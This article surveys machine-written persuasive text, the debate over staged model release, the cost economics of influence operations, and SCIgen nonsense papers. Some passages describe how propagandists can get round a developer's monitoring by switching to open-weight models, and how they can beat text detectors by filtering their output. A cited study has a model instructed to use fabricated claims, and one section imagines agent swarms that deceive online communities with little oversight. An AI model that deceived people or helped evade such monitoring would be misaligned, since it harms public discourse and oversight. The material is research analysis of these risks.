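# Risks from automatically generated persuasive text and the debate over staged model release

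## Machine-written text, persuasion and the ways a model can be released

Machine-written text comes from a program that either fills in a template or runs a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2005 a conference accepted a nonsense paper that a program had written. Language models now write news articles, letters to officials, research papers and reviews of those papers, and they can argue with a reader who disagrees. Critics fear propaganda, fraud and clogged inboxes. One proposed remedy is for developers to limit who may use a model, or to release it in stages.

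The debate over staged release began in February 2019, when OpenAI, an AI developer, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), cited concerns about "malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI then published four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues defended this procedure in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), but researchers still argue about it.

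### Two ways for a program to write

The older method starts with a person who writes a grammar by hand. A toy version needs only a few rules:

- SENTENCE becomes "We prove that THING and THING are RELATION."
- THING becomes "distributed hash tables", or "Byzantine fault tolerance", or "scalable THING".
- RELATION becomes "largely incompatible" or "entirely the same".

The program begins with SENTENCE and replaces each word in capitals with one of its options, picked at random, until none remain. One run might give "We prove that scalable distributed hash tables and Byzantine fault tolerance are largely incompatible." A frame with three slots and fifty options for each can produce 125,000 sentences. SCIgen, which three MIT students wrote in 2005 to produce fake computer-science papers, works this way. *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*, an MIT News article, compares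 it to Mad Libs, in which players fill in the blanks in a story.

Computer scientists call such a grammar context-free because the options for a slot do not depend on the surrounding text. This is also why the output makes no sense. Although each sentence is grammatical, it has no connection to the one before.

A language model works from the context. It takes the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then the product of these steps:

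$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on eight million web pages with the single task of predicting the next word from the words before it. The model learned the patterns of news stories and product reviews because they helped it make these predictions, without anyone writing rules for either. Developers now add post-training, further training that shapes how a model behaves, so that it answers a question where GPT-2 might simply have continued the text.

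GPT-2's obvious improvement was its ability to stay on one subject for a page or more, although OpenAI also reported abrupt changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water. OpenAI judged about half the samples on familiar subjects such as Brexit to be reasonable. Users also gained control over the text through the opening words, which set its topic and style. After further training the model on Amazon reviews, users could also request a review with a given star rating.

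Template programs were never expensive to run, but their grammars took time to write. SCIgen's took a week or two, and the program could write only about computer science. With a language model, the developer pays for training, and users can then change the subject or point of view by adding a line of instructions. In September 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, charged $50 per million tokens of output from its Claude Fable 5.1 model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so a 700-word article cost about five cents to generate.

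Language models can also compose replies, whereas template programs could give only canned ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had champion debaters and AI systems try to persuade people in typed conversation. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once.

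### Four harms that need separate evidence

OpenAI's 2019 list of feared misuses included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. Lists like this group together at least four harms, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

Machine-written text can mislead readers about who wrote it, even if every fact in it is true. For example, a program could write to a member of parliament under the name of a voter who does not exist. The member would then be mistaken about who wrote the letter and how many voters care about the issue.

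Falsehood needs no such disguise: a chatbot that everybody knows to be a chatbot can give a user an invented crime figure.

Changing people's opinions is harder to classify, since people also do it through honest argument. A campaign's openly labelled chatbot might use correct figures to talk a voter out of supporting a new railway. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness, from rational persuasion, but add that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

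Machine-written text can also be used to flood a government office that invites public comment and has to read what arrives. At Anthropic's September price, generating 10,000 different letters of 300 words each would cost about $200. At two minutes a letter, the staff would need more than 330 hours to read them. Even accurate letters that persuade no one do harm, because they take up the staff's time.

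Some evidence already shows that one of these harms can change without the others. Labelling text as AI-generated tells readers where it came from, but Bengio and colleagues report that labels have not proved effective at reducing manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion did not measurably increase. This is a weak test because the instruction added so few falsehoods, and a model that lied constantly might be more or less persuasive. The harms can also occur together. In the same experiments, the instruction to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight, but only 62 per cent of the claims that one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made under it were accurate, compared with 78 per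 cent under other instructions.

### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion between people who saw a message and a control group who did not. Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study of opinions on charging drivers to enter a city's centre. Half of them, chosen at random, read a machine-written article in favour of the charge, and the other half read something unrelated. Everyone then rates their agreement with the charge from 0 to 100. If the article's readers average 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points, which researchers usually report as percentage points.

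The eight-point difference is an average, not the percentage of readers who changed sides. Every reader might have moved by eight points, or one in ten by eighty. The control group is needed even if readers are asked both before and after reading the article. If both groups had averaged 49 at the start, a before-and-after comparison without the control group would have put the article's effect at nine points, including one that arose without it.

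The choice of control matters too. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with an AI system about a neutral topic, so that the experience of chatting could not itself count as persuasion. Comparing the program with a human writer gives a different result. If a human-written article had brought its readers to 57, the program's effect would still be 8 points, but its advantage over the human writer would be only 1. A propagandist could use the first figure to judge whether such text works and the second to judge whether replacing human writers gains anything besides lower costs.

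Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the message. People who choose to read an article in favour of a road charge probably liked the idea already. Randomly assigned groups are alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and other traits, including those that nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, two groups of 500 give a standard error of 30 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.9 points, and a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 12 around the estimate of 8. With 50 people in each group, the interval would stretch from about −4 to 20, and the study could not rule out that the article had no effect.

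When participants quit an experiment partway through, the groups being compared can become unbalanced. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants left after being assigned to a condition, with some signs that certain conditions lost more than others. The main results held when the team repeated its analysis with each missing answer replaced by that person's earlier opinion.

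Preregistration addresses a different problem, researchers' freedom to choose their analysis after seeing the data. They publish their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. Without such a plan, a team whose article persuaded nobody could try twenty subgroups, such as women over sixty or car owners in the north, and expect about one to pass the usual 5 per cent test by luck. A preregistered team can still search subgroups, but readers can tell which tests were planned and which findings may be luck.

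Neither safeguard makes an experiment resemble ordinary life. Participants are typically paid, and an experimenter gives them the text. Outside the laboratory, as Bengio and colleagues point out, getting text to people often costs more than generating it, and people also hear opposing arguments. An article could have an effect of 8 points among readers but almost no effect on the public if the public never reads it.

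### From internal use to open weights

A language model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The main release decision is therefore whether the developer keeps the weights and runs the model for others, or gives others the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options from fully closed to fully open, and Bengio and colleagues use a similar range.

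| Release option | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | No access, though perhaps a published description | Google's Flamingo | Nothing to reverse |
| Approved partners | Access for selected organisations | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Yes, if the developer runs the model; not reliably if partners hold copies |
| Public app | A page or app for sending requests | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
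| Access through code (an API) | The same for other software, sometimes with further training | Anthropic's Claude 4, OpenAI's GPT-5 | Yes |
| Open weights | A copy to run and alter | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

Restricted access can mean a short list of users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners in April 2026 so that they could look for security flaws in their software, and in June it announced an expansion to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Restricted access can also mean a service that is open to anyone but run by the developer, which can track what users do, limit how fast they generate text and close accounts. Such monitoring is less useful for persuasive text, because a request for a letter against a new railway looks much the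 same whether it comes from a resident or from someone writing in the names of invented residents.

A recent case shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. To comply, the company had to disable both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Access returned on 1 July, Schenck reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026). The order did not concern persuasion, but a developer could withdraw a model over persuasive text in the same way. This would prevent users from generating new text with the hosted model but would not remove letters and articles they had already generated.

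Developers cannot shut off access to a model once they have released its weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy, retrain and redistribute open weights out of the developer's sight. Users can also remove safeguards. Websites that host the files can take them down, which hinders casual users but does little about copies that people have already saved. The same openness lets outside researchers study a model closely and lets people with little money adapt it to their own language or trade. Many arguments about open release therefore focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. For persuasive text, those tools include other models and hired writers. Bengio and colleagues note a difficulty with this standard, which is that each release in a series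 can add little risk while the series as a whole adds a lot.

In a staged release, the developer moves a model along this range in planned steps, by size or by group of users, and watches for harm between steps. This works only while nobody can get access to the later stages early. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and, as Solaiman recounts, the weights leaked twelve days later.

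### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether limits like these are worthwhile depends on several questions of fact, and no single method answers them all. Theoretical work can identify what easily produced text would have to make plentiful before it did damage, and what would stay scarce, such as readers' attention. Submitting a nonsense paper as a hoax tests whether a journal or conference reads what it accepts. Researchers estimate how common machine-written text has become by looking for its statistical traces in published papers and peer reviews, but those traces don't show whether the text did any harm.

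Experiments can establish whether a text changes the minds of people who read it. Evidence of real-world use comes from records of influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway a public while hiding who is behind them. These records show who has used language models and sometimes how many people the operation reached, but only for operations that somebody caught. Developers and outside testers try to find out what a model can do before the public gets it. The record of past releases bears most directly on policy, but it is the hardest to interpret because it has no control group. When a developer holds a model back and little harm follows, nobody can observe what an immediate release would have done.

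## Theories of how cheap text could do harm

Researchers began forecasting how language models would change propaganda before propagandists had used them much. In October 2021, OpenAI and research groups at Stanford and Georgetown universities held a two-day workshop for 30 specialists in disinformation and machine learning. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) built on that workshop in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which predicts how influence operations would change and identifies where defenders could intervene.

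### Actors, behaviour and content

Disinformation researchers often describe a campaign by its actors (who runs it), its behaviour (how they run it) and its content. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change all three.

Cheaper text would draw more actors into propaganda, including groups that could never have afforded to hire many writers. In 2022, for example, a single researcher retrained a public model on posts from the message board 4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 messages there. Firms that sell propaganda to clients would also gain. Limits on access might not stop them, since a firm that also does marketing for honest clients has a good reason to ask for an account.

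Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to change propagandists' behaviour, partly by letting them work at a larger scale. A propagandist who wants a separate article for every combination of five age groups, ten regions and ten occupations needs 500 articles, which is too many for most teams of writers but easy for a model. They also expected new tactics, especially chatbots that argue with people one at a time.

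As for content, they thought models would remove mistakes that had exposed earlier campaigns. Networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting identical text. Russian military intelligence ran a false news site, the Inside Syria Media Center, under the names of invented journalists. Their articles plagiarised one another, and an editor who had received one of them noticed. Another Russian operation hired real freelancers, who looked into their employer and exposed it. A language model can write a fresh article in seconds, so a campaign could avoid both copying text and hiring writers who might investigate it.

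Much of the risk depended on how easy the tools were to use. Fake profile photographs became common in influence operations after a website started generating faces for anyone who visited. Goldstein and colleagues noted that in 2022 there was no comparable free tool for generating large amounts of high-quality text. By the time their work came out in January 2023, ChatGPT had begun to provide one.

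"Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations" (2023) considered defences at four points: when developers build a model, when users get access to it, when the text spreads and when readers form beliefs. It found weaknesses in every defence. Developers could make models more truthful, but successful propaganda usually starts from something true, and an accurate model might be more persuasive. Platforms could make users prove they are human, but a well-funded operator can hire people to pass the test, and an account that has passed may look more trustworthy. Lessons in spotting fake accounts could teach people to dismiss anyone they disagree with as a bot.

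Limits on access to models work only if most developers adopt them, and each developer can win customers by being less strict. Goldstein and colleagues thought that new norms about release could keep propagandists from getting future models but would do little about models already publicly available.

### The cost of a usable post

All of this assumes that a model saves money even though somebody has to check what it writes. The condition is easy to derive. Let *w* be the cost of having a person write one post. A machine draft costs *c* to generate and *r* to check, and a share *p* of the drafts are good enough to use. The operator then needs 1/*p* drafts, on average, for each usable post, so the model saves money when

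$$\frac{c+r}{p}<w,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{c+r}{w}$$

Suppose a worker earns $5.40 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, at 36 cents each. A model can generate a draft for 1 cent, and the same worker can check 90 drafts an hour, at 6 cents each. Using the model saves money if more than 7/36 of the drafts, or about 19 per cent, are usable. If three-quarters are usable, a post costs about 9 cents, and a campaign of 10 million posts saves roughly $2.7 million.

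These figures are near the middle of the ranges that Musser used for a fuller version of the calculation in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and news reports about Russian operations. Nobody had measured how much faster propagandists can check posts than write them, so Musser assumed checking was 2 to 10 times faster, a range borrowed from studies of programmers who use AI suggestions.

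Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges and found that, on average, 25 per cent of drafts had to be usable to break even, with a 95 per cent interval of 12 to 51 per cent. This average is higher than 19 per cent because slow checking raises the break-even point. If checking is only twice as fast as writing, at least half the drafts have to be usable. With three-quarters usable, the average saving on 10 million posts was $3 million, but the interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

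The price of running the model hardly matters. At Anthropic's September 2026 price, a 40-token post costs a fifth of a cent to generate, and making drafts free would lower the break-even in the example only from 19 to 17 per cent. Most of the remaining cost is paying someone to read the drafts. An operator who stopped checking them would pay about a cent per post but would also publish the bad ones. Musser thought this might suit a campaign meant only to distract.

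Musser estimated from Twitter's 2018 to 2021 data releases that campaigns linked to Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each posted more than 10 million tweets. A saving of $3 million is small for a government, but it could decide whether a company or a political group runs a campaign at all. This fits the forecast of new actors better than the forecast of stronger states. Musser's model leaves out the cost of running fake accounts, which can exceed the cost of writing, and any gain in text quality.

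### Monitoring when open models exist

Musser treated a developer's monitoring of its hosted model as an added cost to the propagandist. If each draft has a probability *λ* of exposing the operator, and *P* is the cost of the time spent setting up a new account after each detection, monitoring adds *λP* to the cost of a draft. Musser estimated *P* as the cost of half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, or $6.84 on average.

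In the example above, catching the operator once in every thousand drafts adds less than a cent to the cost of each draft. Catching one draft in a hundred roughly doubles that cost, and at about 3 per cent, generating drafts costs as much as hiring human writers. Musser's average for this break-even rate was 4 per cent, or one detection for every 25 drafts.

An open-weight model changes the sum because the operator can switch to it instead of going back to human writers. If a share *q* of its drafts are usable, monitoring can never cost the operator more per usable post than

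$$(c+r)\left(\frac{1}{q}-\frac{1}{p}\right)$$

If 75 per cent of the hosted model's drafts are usable and 70 per cent of the open model's are, monitoring the hosted model can add only about two-thirds of a cent to the cost of each post, or $67,000 over 10 million posts, before the open model becomes the cheaper choice. Without the open model, monitoring could have cancelled the whole $2.7 million saving.

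Musser's results support the same conclusion. When propagandists had no other model, perfect monitoring could cost them up to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts. When they could use an open model that performed 90 per cent as well, and more than half of each model's drafts were usable, the cost fell below $250,000. Musser also gives a cost of $740,000 for a case in which 75 per cent of the monitored model's drafts are usable and 70 per cent of the open model's. This is probably an error, because the paper's formula yields only about $100,000 at its average values. Even $740,000 would leave propagandists with most of the money they save by using a language model.

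Real propagandists may compare costs less carefully than Musser's economic model assumes. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, presumably because their operators had pasted in its output without checking it. Musser estimates that a propagandist who could adapt an open model for $600 to match a lightly monitored service would save money after about 130,000 posts. Operators who paste in refusals have probably not done this calculation, so monitoring may hold them back more than the economic model predicts.

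### When publication helps attackers

Developers who publish a model often argue that openness helps defenders. The argument comes from computer security, where openness has a good record. Someone who finds a flaw in a program warns its maker, who can often repair it within weeks and send the repair to users through automatic updates. Keeping the flaw secret would gain little, since attackers could well find it themselves.

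Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether this reasoning carries over to AI. Publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but could not have obtained it otherwise, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Within this range, a research paper is enough for a skilled team, while the weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Publication helps defenders if they too lacked the knowledge, and if a remedy exists and can spread easily.

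Harm from machine-written text is hard to remedy because people take a fluent, personal letter as a sign that a person wrote it. This habit is useful, and no software update can change it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare the problem to a method, published by a researcher in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building at a time. Warning the public about fake text leaves readers to detect it themselves and may lead them to distrust true reports as well.

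An attacker can evade a detector of machine-written text by running it on their own articles first and publishing only those that pass. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, and published it partly so that others could learn to recognise such text. They found that articles filtered in this way were harder to catch unless the detector had trained on many of them.

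Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that large platforms needed help from published research. Facebook employed many AI researchers, who were well placed to make the same discoveries themselves. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security and left out the benefits of open science.

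Some harms are harder to remedy than others. An office flooded with machine-written letters can ask writers to sign in, though this may put off some real correspondents. Readers have no such simple protection against a persuasive article. Shevlane and Dafoe ask researchers to consider what the whole field should do, and so set aside the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway. But a developer whose rivals do publish gains little security by holding back alone, which is why later arguments turned to marginal risk.

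### Whether writing was ever the bottleneck

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) disputed the assumption, shared by the theories above, that more or better text would give propaganda more influence. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user read very few of them. A small group of very active users read most of them, and these users sought them out, often because they distrusted institutions or were strong partisans. Anyone who wants a conspiracy theory can already find one, they argued, and a larger supply does not create more demand or give people more time to read.

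Simon, Altay and Mercier also doubted that higher quality would make misleading text much more harmful. Propagandists could already have made their work look more professional but often had not bothered. Better tools also help honest journalists. If people read 99 reliable articles for every misleading one, a 1 per cent rise in reliable reading adds about as many articles as a doubling of misleading reading. They estimated that the appeal of misleading content would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the balance towards misleading content. A model can tailor a message to a person but cannot deliver it, and studies of targeted political advertising had mostly found small effects.

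The comparison of totals is less reassuring if a few people read most of the false stories, because extra reliable news read by everyone else does not help them. The argument about demand also covers only harms to people who seek out misinformation. It does not cover a clerk who has to read public comments or a member of parliament who receives 400 letters from invented voters. Simon, Altay and Mercier note that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

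Their view has held up reasonably well for elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and found that the outsized effects people had predicted did not happen. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published in October 2026, DiResta (2026) accepted that AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns but still treated their effect on public opinion as an open question.

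### Swarms of AI agents

In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside as speculation the idea that chatbots might befriend people on social media and only later start to mislead them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) made a similar idea central to their warning in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. In a malicious swarm, many agents keep the same identities over time, vary their wording while pursuing a shared goal, and adjust to the reactions they get, with little human supervision.

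People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so one operator with many accounts can make an opinion look more widely held than it is. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". Suppose a town is debating a new railway. In January, one operator's forty accounts join the town's gardening, football and parents' groups and chat about everyday topics. In June, they start posting concerns about noise. A resident who belongs to three of the groups concludes that opposition is widespread, although the posts are much weaker evidence of this than the same concerns from forty independent neighbours would be.

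Such a swarm would avoid some of the obstacles sceptics cite. Its accounts would find an audience by joining existing communities and earn trust by staying active for months. It would also remove the largest item in Musser's cost estimate, the person who checks each draft. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 as an example of how relying on people limits cost and speed in ways that AI could lift. In that operation, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

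The same case supports the sceptics equally well, since the operation may have failed because strangers on the internet rarely change anyone's politics. Readers' limited attention also constrains swarms more than Schroeder and colleagues allow. They suggest that a swarm could run millions of small experiments to find the most effective wording. But at the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the sharing rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent takes about 160,000 readers per version, while detecting a doubling takes only about 2,300. A swarm could therefore detect big improvements quickly, but it would run out of readers long before it had tested millions of small ones.

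Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. Platforms could stop rewarding coordinated posts, and users might move to smaller groups or rely more on established news. A swarm also needs accounts that platforms do not close, so the proposed defences target coordinated behaviour rather than the truth of each post.

### Observations that would tell the views apart

The theories disagree about what should happen as models improve, so evidence can count for or against each of them.

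| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap writing brings in new propagandists (Goldstein and colleagues; Musser) | Small groups run campaigns that they could not have afforded before | The same few operators run campaigns of the same size, years after prices fell |
| Publishing models favours attackers (Shevlane and Dafoe) | Groups that could not have built a model misuse a published one before defenders have an answer | Defences built with a published model hold up against attackers who know about them |
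| Reach is the bottleneck (Simon, Altay and Mercier) | Output climbs steeply while audiences stay the same size | Audiences grow along with output, without extra spending on distribution |
| Swarms remove the bottleneck (Schroeder and colleagues) | Opinion shifts in communities that a swarm has joined but not in similar ones | Swarms run for months without gaining real followers or shifting opinion |

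Evidence about swarms will be the hardest to get. If models remove the copied text and clumsy phrasing that exposed earlier campaigns, investigators will mostly catch careless operators. A year without a discovery could then mean that there were no swarms or that nobody noticed them. Schroeder and colleagues propose testing detectors on simulated social networks. A platform could also let researchers plant 100 harmless accounts that behave like a swarm. A year without a discovery would be reassuring if the platform's detectors had caught 90 of these accounts, but would mean very little if they had caught five.

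## Hoax papers and nonsense papers, 2005 to 2021

In 2005 Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, graduate students in computer science at MIT, were tired of emails inviting them to submit papers to conferences. They doubted that some of the organisers had any standards, so they wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense papers, and sent two of its papers to that year's World Multi-Conference on Systemics, Cybernetics and Informatics. The organisers rejected one and accepted the other, "Rooter: A Methodology for the Typical Unification of Access Points and Redundancy", but only as a non-reviewed paper, according to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*. Because the paper was accepted without review, the hoax did not show that a reviewer would mistake nonsense for research.

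The students told the story online, and the organisers withdrew their invitation. Readers had donated money for the trip, so the three went to Orlando anyway, rented a room at the conference venue and gave randomly generated talks wearing fake moustaches. The affair led IEEE, a large professional body for engineers that publishes research, to stop sponsoring the conference, as MIT News reported ten years later.

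### Form without content

SCIgen grew out of a generator of high-school essays at SparkNotes, a study-guide website that Krohn had co-founded. In a grammar of this kind, the text that fills one blank can contain further blanks. A small invented example has five rules:

- CLAIM becomes "Although EXPERTS doubt it, SYSTEM can replace SYSTEM."
- EXPERTS becomes "cryptographers" or "many physicists".
- SYSTEM becomes "THING" or "QUALITY SYSTEM".
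- QUALITY becomes "probabilistic" or "wireless".
- THING becomes "hash tables" or "web browsers".

One run of the program might go like this:

1. CLAIM
2. Although EXPERTS doubt it, SYSTEM can replace SYSTEM.
3. Although cryptographers doubt it, SYSTEM can replace SYSTEM.
4. Although cryptographers doubt it, QUALITY SYSTEM can replace SYSTEM.
5. Although cryptographers doubt it, probabilistic SYSTEM can replace SYSTEM.
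6. Although cryptographers doubt it, probabilistic THING can replace THING.
7. Although cryptographers doubt it, probabilistic hash tables can replace web browsers.

The sentence reads like a finding that overturns expert opinion only because the person who wrote the first rule gave it that form. The program fills in the details at random, and it has no information about hash tables that could make one choice better than another. It could equally have produced "Although many physicists doubt it, web browsers can replace wireless web browsers."

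SCIgen builds whole papers from templates, with a title, abstract, introduction, model, evaluation, bibliography and randomly generated graphs, so a reader who skims for the usual parts will find them. Labbé, Labbé and Portet list some of the templates in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*. One template, with blanks for a group of people and a noun, produced the opening of the "Rooter" abstract: "Many physicists would agree that, had it not been for congestion control".

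### An author made of generated papers

In April 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used SCIgen to invent a researcher called Ike Antkare ("I can't care"). Labbé wanted to inflate Antkare's h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Someone whose five papers have 10, 8, 4, 3 and 1 citations has an h-index of 3.

Labbé generated about 100 papers, each of which cited all of them, including itself, so an index that found every paper would give Antkare an h-index of about 100. Google Scholar, which collects papers from the web automatically, gave Antkare an h-index of 94, according to Nature's *Publishers withdraw more than 120 gibberish papers*. Labbé (2018) recalled in *Trends in Gaming Indicators* that this ranked Antkare 21st among the world's most cited scientists, ahead of Einstein at 36th. Each fake also cited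 one other document that listed only genuine papers, presumably to link the fakes to the real literature.

No editor or reviewer took part, so the experiment tested only how citations were counted. But it showed that a nonsense paper could raise other papers' citation counts, since its references are counted even if nobody reads it. Researchers at the University of Granada later raised their Google Scholar scores with six fake papers that cited their earlier work.

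### Searching the archives

Labbé then looked for SCIgen papers that publishers had accepted. The method compares how often each word occurs in two texts. If word *i* occurs $F_{iA}$ times in text *A* and $F_{iB}$ times in text *B*, and the texts have $N_A$ and $N_B$ words, the distance between them is

$$D(A,B)=\frac{\sum_i |F_{iA}-F_{iB}|}{N_A+N_B}$$

For texts of different lengths, the program first scales down the counts from the longer one. Suppose two ten-word texts both contain "the" three times and "network" twice but share no other words. The differences in their word counts add up to 10, and dividing by the combined 20 words gives a distance of 0.5. Identical word counts give 0, and texts with no shared words give 1.

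The program measures the distance from a suspect paper to each known SCIgen paper in a collection, and flags it if the nearest one is closer than a set threshold. In *SciDetect*, Labbé (2024) puts the risk of error below one in 100,000.

This works because SCIgen draws on the same stock of words every time, like a single author who always writes about the same subject. Labbé and colleagues found about 1,540 different words in a typical 10,000-word stretch of its output, compared with about 2,180 in real computer-science papers. The average distance between SCIgen papers and real ones was 0.62, much greater than the average between real papers in the same field.

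The method failed on the output of a program that had learned its vocabulary from real text. Labbé and colleagues also tested imitations of Barack Obama's speeches, written by a program that chose each word according to which words had followed the previous ones in the originals. A person could see at once that the imitations were gibberish, but the distance measure grouped them with the real speeches. Language models also learn their vocabulary from real text, so the method's success with SCIgen papers is little reason to expect it to detect text from language models.

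By early 2014 Labbé had found more than 120 SCIgen papers in over 30 sets of conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. IEEE had published more than 100 of them and Springer 16. That February, Nature reported that both publishers were withdrawing them. IEEE had already removed a first batch of 85 about two years earlier, after hearing from Labbé. It gave no explanation on the web pages of the papers it removed.

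Unlike the conference that accepted "Rooter", some of these venues said they had reviewed the papers. Springer confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed, and some conferences claimed to accept as few as 28 per cent of submissions. One 2009 conference published 150 papers, including four from SCIgen and one that appeared twice under different titles.

Springer then paid for the development of SciDetect, a free program that recognises SCIgen's output. Even so, in 2021 IOP Publishing retracted five papers, including "Neural Networks Considered Harmful", that showed clear signs of coming from SCIgen or a similar program. SciDetect had been out for at least three years when IOP published them, between 2018 and 2020 according to Axios' *Publisher retracts computer-generated research papers*. Either IOP did not run a detector or its detector missed them. Shevlane and Dafoe had asked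 whether a remedy exists and can spread easily, and in this case a free one existed but did not keep the papers out.

### What the counts leave out

Comparing word counts requires the full text, and Labbé could not automatically download everything in the subscription databases. The method also works better on papers generated entirely by SCIgen than on papers that contain only a few of its paragraphs. IEEE sold one partly generated paper, from a 2014 conference, until March 2016. Searching for telltale phrases helps with both problems, because SCIgen's rules contain fixed wording that a full-text search engine can find anywhere in a paper.

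Cabanac and Labbé (2021), in *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, built a detector for papers written from such grammars and found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers. They estimated that such papers made up 75 of every million papers in computing and 4.29 of every million across all fields. About one in six of the detector's flags was a false alarm. Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed 34, and they still offered the other 197 without a warning. Three publishers accounted for 150 of the papers, according to extracts from a Nature report in St. Cloud State University's *publish or perish*.

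These figures describe published papers, so they cannot show how often reviewers let nonsense through. Suppose a field publishes a million papers and 75 of them come from SCIgen. If fraudsters submitted 100 SCIgen papers, reviewers accepted three-quarters of them, but if fraudsters submitted 10,000, reviewers stopped more than 99 per cent. The archive would look the same in both cases, and also if fraudsters had submitted thousands of papers from another program that nobody had thought to search for.

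A hoax has a known number of submissions, but the hoaxers choose the target. SCIgen's website, quoted in Durusau's *SCIgen* (2013), recommended the program for conferences "that you suspect might have very low submission standards". Failed hoaxes also attract less attention, so a list of famous successes makes hoaxes look easier than they are.

A better test would send comparable papers to many venues and count the rejections. The journalist John Bohannon did something like this in 2013, when he sent deliberately flawed papers, none of them from SCIgen, to more than 300 open-access journals, which are free to read and often charge authors. About half accepted them, which gives a real acceptance rate. But Retraction Watch pointed out in *Springer, IEEE withdrawing more than 120 nonsense papers* (2014) that Bohannon included no traditional subscription journals, so his result could not show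 that open-access journals were worse. All the SCIgen papers that Labbé had reported by then came from subscription services.

The repository arXiv kept SCIgen papers out without peer review. It posts papers free, but first runs an automatic check based on the frequency of common words. In 2018 Labbé knew of no SCIgen paper that had got in, though he later showed that arXiv had posted a paper from Mathgen, a version of SCIgen for mathematics.

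### Quotas and citations

Nobody knows who submitted most of these papers. Most of the conferences in Labbé's 2014 collection took place in China, and most of the named authors had Chinese affiliations, but they did not necessarily submit the papers themselves. One named author told Nature that he had first heard of his paper when the conference organisers contacted his university. Another said he had submitted his to test a conference. As Richard Van Noorden, the journalist who broke the story, pointed out in reply to readers, this is unlikely to explain many of the others, since hoaxers usually announce their success.

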